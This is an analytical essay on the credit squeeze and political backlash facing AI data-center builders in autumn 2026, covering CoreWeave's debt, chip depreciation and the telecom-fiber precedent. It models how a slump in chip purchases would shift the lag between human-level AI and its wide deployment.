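Lenders were still growing more confident in mid-2026. Stan (2026) reported in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* that the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion in June at 7 percent interest, down from 10 percent the previous November, for a data center that CoreWeave will use.

By September, bond buyers had become wary of AI companies but were still eager to buy the debt of banks and industrial firms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). That month the developers of another CoreWeave site, near Richmond, Virginia, had to pay 9.25 percent on $1.1 billion of bonds. *AI算力融资正被重新定价*, a Chinese report by 赵, puts the site's 15-year lease at $2.94 billion, or $196 million a year. Interest at 9.25 percent takes about half of that annual income, whereas at 7 percent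 it would have taken two fifths. This project can afford the higher rate, but one with a thinner margin might not be able to.

The sell-off began in October. A bond's *yield* is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. CoreWeave issued bonds in June at a yield of 9.675 percent, and by October 16 they yielded about 15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By December 2, its *unsecured* bonds, which are not backed by chips or buildings, yielded around 17.5 percent. CoreWeave still pays the original interest on its old bonds, but the higher yield indicates what it would pay on new unsecured loans. The company says it will avoid such loans through 2027.

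CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion in June and about $46.9 billion by its November results, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter interest bill was $846 million, four times its operating income, and it expects to pay more than $1 billion in the fourth quarter. Parekh's *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026) cites a New York Times report that prices in the bond market in October implied a more than 60 percent chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations.

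Investors have not treated all AI borrowers alike. Reuters compared 110 bonds for CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. The table shows how much the bonds' *spreads* (their yields above that of a safe benchmark) rose in the three months to early December. Figures for groups, and for companies with several bonds, are medians.

| Borrower | Rise in spread, percentage points |
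|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Black Pearl Compute, with Amazon as tenant | 0.61 |
| Data center projects as a group | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, with CoreWeave as tenant | 2.90 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured | 5.57 |

Black Pearl and Galaxy are both landlords, but investors trust Black Pearl's tenant, Amazon, to pay its rent more than they trust Galaxy's tenant, CoreWeave. Delays can also hurt a company's credit. In late November, S&P downgraded Edged Compute's bonds because late power lines had pushed the opening of its Chicago data center into 2028.

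A good customer can still make borrowing affordable, even for CoreWeave, because lenders doubt the company far more than they doubt chips with a paying customer. The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* reports that banks began offering the loan to investors around the start of December, at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate. CoreWeave will use the loan to buy Nvidia chips for a data center in Dalton, Georgia, and repay it from Meta's payments for the chips. Meanwhile, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 traded below 75 cents on the dollar.

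Projects without such backing pay much more to borrow. The German article *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports at least 18 data center deals at yields of 10 percent or more. Yields on even the best-rated data center bonds rose from less than 5 percent at the start of the year to nearly 7 percent in October, and a Morgan Stanley strategist thought issuing new bonds would become much harder above about 8 percent. Banks have also tightened their terms for loans that hyperscalers guarantee, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026). This would be more worrying than CoreWeave's yields, but the site uses AI to help relay Reuters reporting, and the Meta loan suggests that such deals are still possible.

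The companies with the most left to build have had particular difficulty raising money.

| Company | Running | Contracted or planned | Setback in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1.7 GW | 4.6 GW | Unsecured borrowing became too expensive |
| Firmus | 46 MW | 912 MW | Withdrew its stock market listing |
| Nscale | about 25,000 chips | nearly 500,000 chips | Microsoft reportedly left its first British site |
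| SB Energy | no finished data center | $430 billion of future revenue | Put its listing on hold |

SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary behind OpenAI's Ohio campus, still needs $174 billion to deliver what it has promised. Nscale says its relationship with Microsoft hasn't changed. The figures for both companies come from Parekh, and those for Firmus come from *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* (Weber, Sriram and Renbarger, 2026).

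The hyperscalers can still borrow, and they seem to be rushing to do so. Mint reports that Microsoft sold $25 billion of debt the day after its results, its first sale since 2017. It also reports that Oracle sold $10 billion of notes after saying in June that it would issue no more in 2026. By early December the hyperscalers had raised $279 billion from bonds, over two and a half times their total for 2025. So far the squeeze has mainly shifted construction towards companies with other income.

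### Voters and permits

Construction also became harder for political reasons. On November 3, Democrats who had promised to pause new data center permits and tighten construction rules won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres*. Voters also decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, 40 of them against the industry.

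Opposition had been growing for months. By mid-October 2026, at least 47 large projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked that year, according to a count by the data firm RegLayer that Parekh cites. Over 1,000 American communities had tried to impose moratoriums or other restrictions. The research firm Bernstein considered only about 35 percent of the planned US capacity credible, so many of the projects voters might stop were unlikely to be built anyway.

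Campaign promises may also turn into milder rules. Mint reports that Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants new permits to come with more local control and more concessions from data center owners, which is less than a full pause. She has said that permits already issued will stand. This protects running chips and most half-built sites, so the burden falls on projects that haven't started. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, says almost all of his company's power is online or permitted, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). A campus built in stages, such as OpenAI's in Ohio, could be more exposed if its later stages need new permits.

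OpenAI responded on November 5 with policies it had been preparing since August. It will stop asking public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements about future sites, and it will show residents its construction plans and their likely effects on traffic, noise and lighting. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised 2,500 long-term jobs at an Ohio site. The Indian Express reports that the next day OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep building. Google had just announced a $17 billion data center in Wyoming, its first in that state. Some projects will probably move to places that still welcome them, which would delay those projects but not necessarily end them.

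### Whether customers are leaving too

A shortage of credit slows new construction, but chips already running are at risk only if customers stop paying for them. Few customers had stopped by the end of November. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was 168 percent higher than a year earlier. The company added more than 200 MW of active power and raised the lower end of its 2026 capital spending forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion because it expected to deliver capacity sooner than planned. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its spending in 2027. Alphabet and Amazon still plan to increase their capital spending.

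Rents support what the companies say. One-year contracts for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In mid-October 2026, during the sell-off, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These figures measure different things, so the exact rise is uncertain, but H100 rents were clearly higher in the autumn than a year before. This conflicts with The Information's headline about falling rental rates, unless the headline was about newer servers. The rent of Nvidia's newer B300 fell by 5.7 percent in the last full week of November.

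Customer spending has also grown. Mint cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that businesses spent $177 billion on AI services in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $33 billion in all of 2025. Friar said OpenAI's business grew 70 percent in the third quarter.

There are also some signs of weakness. Data from the business payments company Ramp showed spending on AI tokens levelling off in October, Weber and colleagues report. The chip executive Hock Tan said most companies can't find any return on their AI spending. If he is right, some will eventually spend less. Bernstein's analysts expect CoreWeave to be among the first and hardest hit once the shortage of computing power eases, The Standard reports. The short seller Jim Chanos, who profits if CoreWeave's shares fall, puts its pre-tax return on invested capital at only 2 to 3 percent. That is far below the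 interest rate it pays, although many of its newest chips have had little time to earn anything.

The events of autumn 2026 therefore look more like a shortage of money for building than a fall in the use of AI. The shortage could still cause use to fall, because AI developers pay for computing partly with investors' money.

### Telecom fiber after 2001

The usual precedent is the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber for internet traffic that took years to arrive. Parekh puts investment in the internet and telecom at 1.1 percent of US GDP at its peak, and the AI build-out at 3.6 percent. Epoch AI puts spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking at only 1.4 percent in early 2026. Relative to GDP, the AI boom is therefore slightly larger or several times larger than the telecom boom, depending on which spending is counted.

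After the crash, most of the new fiber was *dark*, meaning no equipment was sending light through it. Estimates from the time generally put the share in use below 10 percent. They were imprecise, partly because better equipment kept increasing how much data each strand could carry, which made the surplus larger.

The fiber networks remained usable after their builders lost money. Global Crossing, which owned cables under several oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of the company and took control at the end of 2003. Level 3, another owner of fiber networks, bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion, including debt. Other fiber went to companies that had not paid to lay it, including Google, which was acquiring dark fiber by the mid-2000s. Online video and cloud services used much of the capacity several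 years after the original investors had lost their money.

Unlike dark fiber, nearly all AI chips are already in use. A crash would therefore probably leave far less equipment idle at first, although chips on order could arrive after demand had fallen. Chips also age faster than fiber, which lasts for decades and can carry more data if its owner replaces the equipment at each end. A data center's building and grid connection are long-lived too, but the site makes up only about a third of the cost, according to Epoch AI's figures.

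The precedent is therefore most useful for empty buildings. If a developer runs out of money after finishing the walls and the power supply, the building is like dark fiber. A richer company can buy the building cheaply and fill it with chips later. Timing matters more for the chips. Most of them would still be there to run human-level AI if it arrived a year or two after a crash, but they would be nearly worthless if it took ten years.

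### How long chips last

Estimates of a chip's useful life range from about three to six years, partly because some count the years until the chip wears out, others until it is too old to compete for customers, and others until its owner has finished writing off its cost.

Owners often give chips an accounting life of six years, which under *straight-line depreciation* means writing off a sixth of the price each year. The investor Michael Burry has questioned whether customers will keep paying for old chips once newer ones come out (a16z's *Charts of the Week* describes the dispute). If they won't, owners are recording too little depreciation and too much profit.

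CoreWeave's profit depends heavily on how long its equipment is assumed to last. In the third quarter, depreciation reduced its adjusted earnings by about $1.9 billion, leaving an adjusted operating profit of $379 million. If nearly all of that depreciation comes from equipment written off over six years, writing it off over three would roughly double the charge and turn the profit into a loss of about $1.5 billion.

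So far, old chips have earned more than Burry's argument implies. CoreWeave said in 2025 that H100 customers were renewing contracts at only 5 percent below the original price. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100 chips the company had shipped six years earlier were still fully utilized, according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*. In autumn 2026, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that every chip model it tracked rented for 9 to 143 percent more than six-year straight-line depreciation would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. CoreWeave says that rents for A100- and H100-generation chips rose 30 to 50 percent in one quarter.

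All three companies profit when people believe chips last, and a shortage raises the rent of almost any chip that works. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Intrator's remark that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago. At the time of his remark, his newest chips were fetching record prices. There is good evidence that many chips still work after six years, but it can't show what they would earn in a glut. Lehane gave a shorter life, saying data centers must renew their hardware every three to five years. He was arguing that this would create lasting jobs, so he had a reason to favor a low number.

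Burry's argument matters more for investors' returns than for the number of chips in use. A chip whose rent has fallen by 80 percent may be a terrible investment, but at 59 cents an hour it still earns five times the cost of its electricity, so its owner has a reason to keep it running. The number in use would fall if chips broke down or owners replaced them to free up power.

The next table shows what would happen in the extreme case where all chip purchases stopped. It assumes that sales had grown 2.5-fold each year until then, and that every chip stops working after exactly three or six years.

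| Years after purchases stop | Still working, three-year life | Still working, six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 97% |
| 3 | 0% | 94% |
| 4 | 0% | 84% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% |

The percentages are shares of all the computing power ever sold. They stay high at first because rapid growth means that much of the fleet is new. Real chips would fail gradually, so the three-year column would drop less suddenly. But a very large part of the fleet would still wear out at about the same time, and its owners would then need a great deal of money to replace it.

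Buildings and grid connections would outlast several generations of chips. Developers sign leases of 15 to 20 years for them, and CoreWeave rents the capacity out for shorter periods, which is one reason investors worry about the company. An old building may need new cooling and wiring to hold the latest chips, since each generation tends to use more power per rack, but its owner would already have the land, permits and electricity.

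## How a slowdown or collapse would change the deployment lag

A slump in investment would change the wait between human-level AI and its wide use, even though most AI chips would keep running. Epoch AI expects computing to keep growing until 2030, but its *AI 2030* lists investor sentiment and tighter regulation among the most credible reasons it might not.

### A shorter lag but a later date

A slump could lengthen or shorten the deployment lag. Companies buy fewer chips, so the fleet can run fewer AI workers at any given date, which lengthens the lag. But researchers also get fewer chips, so AI may reach the capability threshold later, which gives companies more time to add chips before the lag begins. Meanwhile, better software keeps lowering the compute each worker needs, so the same chips can run more workers every year.

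*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats better software as equivalent to a larger fleet. It multiplies the gains from better chips, more investment and better algorithms into a single growth rate, conservatively about ten times a year. Chips and algorithms would keep improving for a while without the investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly expects progress to depend more on algorithms if AI fails to earn enough revenue and companies cut their spending.

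A later threshold can shorten the lag, but it can't bring wide deployment any closer:

**date of wide deployment = the threshold, or the date when the fleet can run enough workers, whichever is later**

Suppose the fleet will be large enough at the end of 2031. The lag is three years if human-level AI arrives at the end of 2028 and one year if it arrives at the end of 2030, but employers get their AI workers at the end of 2031 in both cases.

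### Why a fast-growing fleet is young

A fleet that has grown quickly consists mostly of new chips. The table is for a hypothetical fleet that has tripled every year and whose chips each last exactly five years.

| Year bought | Share of the fleet at the end of 2026 | Year the chips stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.8% | 2027 |
| 2023 | 2.5% | 2028 |
| 2024 | 7.4% | 2029 |
| 2025 | 22.3% | 2030 |
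| 2026 | 66.9% | 2031 |

If companies stopped buying chips at the end of 2026, the fleet would shrink by about 3 percent in two years and by a third in four. The rest would stop working during the fifth year. If the fleet had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, as chip sales have since 2024, it would have shrunk by 5 percent after two years and 39 percent after four.

OpenAI's fleet is even younger. Epoch AI estimates that it grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, so at least 77 percent of its computing power was less than a year old.

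### An illustrative slump

The next table is also an illustration, not a forecast. In it, the fleet at the end of 2026 equals 1, and compute per worker halves every year. Human-level AI arrives at the end of 2028, or at the end of 2030 if the slump delays it. The takeover share stays the same throughout.

Worker numbers are multiples of how many workers the fleet could run at the end of 2026 if human-level AI already existed. In the middle case, five laboratories could run 12.6 million workers at that point, so a value of 100 would mean 1.26 billion.

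| Chip purchases after 2026 | Workers, end of 2028 | Workers, end of 2030 | Fleet can run 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet keeps tripling | 36 | 1,296 | July 2029 |
| Same spending each year as in 2026 | 14 | 139 | September 2030 |
| Same computing power each year as in 2026 | 9 | 54 | November 2031 |
| None | 4 | 11 | Never |

If the fleet keeps tripling every year, it will be nine times as large after two years. By then each worker will need a quarter as much compute, so the fleet will be able to run 36 times as many workers (9 × 4).

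If companies buy the same computing power every year as in 2026, they add 0.67 each time. At the end of 2028, the working chips are those bought from 2024 to 2028:

0.07 + 0.22 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 2.3

Multiplying by 4 gives about 9 workers. By the end of 2030, all the working chips come from five equal years of purchases, and the fleet has levelled off at 3.35. Better software multiplies this by 16, which gives 54 workers.

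The same spending buys more than that because chips keep improving. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), performance per dollar of chip spending has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a company with a flat budget would buy almost five times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2026. The row slightly overstates the fleet because buildings and power equipment don't get cheaper as fast as chips do.

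If AI reaches the threshold at the end of 2028, the lag to a hundredfold increase is seven months with continued tripling and almost three years with constant purchases of computing power. If the slump delays the threshold until the end of 2030, the lag with constant purchases is only 11 months, but wide deployment still comes 28 months later than it would with continued tripling.

With no new chip purchases, the number of workers peaks at about 11 in early 2031. It then falls to zero within the year, regardless of software progress, because the chips bought in 2026 wear out.

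A slump would matter much less if the target were smaller. Ten times the 2026 number would be 126 million AI workers, slightly fewer than the 135 million full-time workers in the United States. A fleet that kept tripling could run that many before the threshold at the end of 2028. If purchases of computing power stayed constant instead, the fleet could run that many in early 2029.

### How fast software improves

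The dates depend heavily on how quickly compute per worker falls. The table shows when the fleet could run 100 times as many workers if compute per worker halves every six months, every year or every two years.

| Chip purchases after 2026 | Halves in six months | Halves in a year | Halves in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet keeps tripling | November 2028 | July 2029 | March 2030 |
| Same spending each year | April 2029 | September 2030 | May 2032 |
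| Same computing power each year | August 2029 | November 2031 | October 2036 |
| None | June 2030 | Never | Never |

If software improves at the fastest of these rates, even a complete stop in purchases would delay the target by only about a year and a half. At the slowest rate, holding purchases constant would delay it by more than six years. Software matters most when the fleet has stopped growing, because it is then the only source of progress toward the target.

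Some recent rates are close to the fast end. The forum post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* cites an Epoch AI finding that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed performance halved every eight or nine months. Fitzgerald reports that Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But Meta calls Muse very compute-intensive, so some savings may be easy to find, and some of the improvement could come from cheaper chips.

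Those rates also come from a period when research budgets were growing quickly. A slump would reduce the number of experiments, so software might improve more slowly when it was most needed.

### How slower compute growth delays capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown in computing would affect METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The researchers estimated from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data that the company's computing for research and training also grew at a steady rate from 2018.

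In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need chips, and new ideas can get harder to find. When the computing used for experiments grows steadily, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to that growth. Both parts then depend on computing, which gives

**growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of research and training compute.**

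If computing grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. An AI system that was two years away would then be four years away, so a threshold due at the end of 2028 would slip to the end of 2030. The scenario table uses this two-year delay.

The researchers tested part of the model on two families of open language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with the same methods. The researchers' model predicts that the time horizon will rise with training compute along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95 percent after they corrected for differences in the amount of training data. But the line seemed to flatten for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

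They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in computing slows from around 2028. Models that complete one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and models that complete them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the wait comes after growth slows. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

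These dates are based on plans OpenAI made in 2025, before the industry's spending surged, so the proportional rule is more useful than the dates. The rule also roughly holds when research depends on people as well as chips. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing, halving the growth of computing slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

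### Whether AI research could continue without more chips

The more serious objection is that AI might soon improve AI without needing more chips, which Whitfill and colleagues rule out by assumption. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), progress would speed up on its own, without more computing or staff, if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The paper's rough estimate of the actual increase is about 9 percent for the period since companies released AI agents that write software, and the figure has been rising.

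On that estimate, AI progress would slow if computing stopped growing in 2027. A slump a few years later might affect the threshold less, because AI would be doing more of the research. But AI systems doing research would still need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024.

Another disputed point is whether better algorithms help equally at every scale. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, an improvement might add the same amount of capability to small and large training runs, or much more to large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the second view for the main stage of training. It finds that efficiency rose by a factor in the tens of thousands for developers who kept enlarging their training runs, but by much less for those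 who didn't. If so, a developer that stopped enlarging its runs would miss much of the benefit of new algorithms, and might never discover some of them.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, includes a slowdown in its later forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as possible limits on growth. Most progress towards AGI in its simulations comes from software, but in some runs self-improvement stalls until developers get more computing power.

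METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a similar path for computing power, which grows 2.6 times a year until 2029. Annual growth then falls gradually from 2 times in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058. Even with this slowdown, the median forecast is that AI will automate over 99 percent of AI research in 2032. The path does not include a collapse, though. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, says progress could stall if computing power and staff were no longer growing quickly around 2030 and nobody found new methods to spend resources on.

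Kwa's equations can also show what happens to software if chips and staff stop growing altogether. Leaving out any extra help from AI, they give

**software gain after t years = (1 + β × r × t)^(1/β).**

Here r is the continuous growth rate before the stop, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Kwa assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, so r is about 1.6, and that β is between 0.3 and 1. Software efficiency would then rise 4- to 10-fold in two years and 7- to 36-fold in four. The scenario table assumes that compute per worker halves every year, which requires a 4-fold gain in two years and a 16-fold gain in four, so its assumption is plausible even in a severe slump.

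In this calculation, the growth rate halves after seven months to two years. A commenter on the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* guessed two or three years, because companies would learn to use their existing chips and staff better. Either way, software would keep closing the gap for a few years, but its progress would eventually slow.

### A squeeze on neoclouds and a plateau in spending

The slump of autumn 2026 has mostly affected neoclouds and other indebted builders. Parekh reports that AI companies worldwide issued $23 billion of debt in September, down from $113 billion in June. But monthly totals vary widely, and Microsoft's later $25 billion debt sale alone exceeded September's total.

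Five large companies owned 71 percent of the fleet at the end of 2025, which limits the effect of a squeeze on everyone else. Suppose every other buyer stopped buying chips at the end of 2026, the five companies kept growing at the old pace, and nobody took over the abandoned orders. If the other buyers would otherwise have bought 29 percent of new chips, matching their share of the fleet, the fleet could run 27 times as many workers at the end of 2028 instead of 36. That would delay a hundredfold increase by about two months.

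Some neoclouds would keep operating. CoreWeave expects customers to provide about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*. Its rival Nebius has moved some late capacity into the second quarter of 2027 without cancelling it. Mint suggests that hyperscalers might also pay less for chips if neoclouds stopped bidding for them. A developer that relied on a failing neocloud could lose months, but others would barely be affected.

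A plateau in everyone's spending would matter more. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing used for the largest training runs would then grow by a factor of only 1.4 a year, down from 3.55. It would grow about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, then take another 22 years to grow that much again. Other commenters expected a milder slowdown, partly because chip designers would have to accept lower profit margins.

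In the scenario table, constant spending from 2027 would make the fleet nine times larger by early 2031. It would have reached that size at the end of 2028 if it had kept tripling. By the rule of Whitfill and colleagues, the threshold would therefore slip to early 2031, provided research kept its share of the chips. The effect on the lag would depend on software:

| | Threshold | Fleet can run 100 times as many workers | Lag |
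|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet keeps tripling | End of 2028 | July 2029 | 7 months |
| Constant spending, compute per worker halves yearly | Early 2031 | September 2030 | None |
| Constant spending, compute per worker halves every two years | Early 2031 | May 2032 | About 16 months |

The slower rate is the more consistent assumption, because a slump that delays the threshold by slowing research should also slow other software improvements. A plateau could lengthen the lag or remove it, but wide deployment would come one and a half to three years later either way.

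Developers could avoid part of the delay by using a larger share of the existing fleet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used less than a quarter of it at the end of 2025. They could therefore increase their computing power about fourfold without any new chips, which equals about 15 months of growth at a rate of tripling every year. Rents would probably be low in a slump, but developers would still need money from investors or customers to pay them.

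### A collapse

If purchases stopped completely, the existing chips might wear out before human-level AI arrived. Two more years of progress at Kwa's rates, with software improving fivefold and computing growing 2.6-fold each year, would multiply effective computing by 169. If the number of chips and staff stayed fixed and AI gave no extra help, software improvements alone would take almost eight years to achieve the same gain, even with β as low as 0.3, and every chip with a five-year life would have stopped working by then.

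So unless human-level AI was very close when the collapse began, the lag would depend more on the recovery than on the chips of 2026. If purchases stopped for two years and the fleet then began to triple again, it could run a hundred times as many workers in October 2030, 15 months later than without the pause. The delay is shorter than the pause because software would keep improving in the meantime.

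That example assumes that suppliers can restart at once, which gets less likely the longer a collapse lasts. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives lead times of about half a year for buying chips, one to three years for building large data centers, and four to five years for a new advanced chip factory. Buyers could first fill empty buildings with chips from existing factories, which would have spare capacity. But if chipmakers had cancelled their new factories, growth would stall again after the first wave of orders.

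The worst time to reach the threshold would be two or three years into a collapse. Companies would then know that more chips were worth buying, but their existing chips would be ageing and they would have little under construction. This would be similar to purely reactive investment, except that companies would still have the chips and buildings from the boom.

### Building limits in the United States alone

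Limits on construction in one country would move some data centers elsewhere. The United States has received about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, so other countries would need time to absorb its share. If American purchases stayed at their 2026 level while the rest of the world kept tripling its fleet, the world could run 17 times as many AI workers at the end of 2028 as in 2026, instead of 36 times as many. A hundredfold increase would come in February 2030, seven months later than it otherwise would.

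If half the blocked American chips were installed abroad, the figure for 2028 would be 26. Installing them would require sites with power and about two years of construction. China has far less existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The limits would probably have little effect before 2028, because American builders can still finish projects that already have permits. They might not delay the threshold much either, because AI developers could outbid other users for the existing American data centers when chips are scarce. The deployment lag would then grow, since research would continue at nearly the old pace while the fleet fell behind.

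### Training pauses while construction continues

The reverse would happen if developers paused training, for safety or by law, while data center construction continued. Suppose a pause moved the threshold from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030 and the fleet kept tripling each year. The fleet would then be 81 times its 2026 size. If the compute needed per worker also kept halving each year, the fleet could run 1,296 times as many workers as in 2026. Even if compute per worker did not fall in those four years, the fleet could run 81 times as many workers, compared with 36 times as many at the end of 2028 without a pause.

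With yearly halving, there would be no lag before a hundredfold increase. Wide deployment could begin at the end of 2030, about 17 months later than without the pause, but it would start with 13 times the target number of workers. A pause would therefore give people more time to prepare before human-level AI arrives, but less time to adjust afterwards.

Progress could also jump when the pause ended. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and a developer that had waited two years could train on a much larger cluster. If the pause covered only large training runs, smaller experiments would have improved the algorithms as well. A pause on all AI research would make the jump smaller, but the developer could still use the larger cluster.

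However, construction might not continue at the same rate. Fitzgerald forecasts $1 trillion in hyperscaler spending for 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Most projects begun before a pause would finish within about two years, and customers of present models would still pay for capacity. But developers could use some of their research chips to serve those customers, which at Anthropic would free as much as two thirds of its computing. That would reduce the need for new data centers, and after a pause of more than two years, the fleet could be growing much more slowly by the time training resumed.
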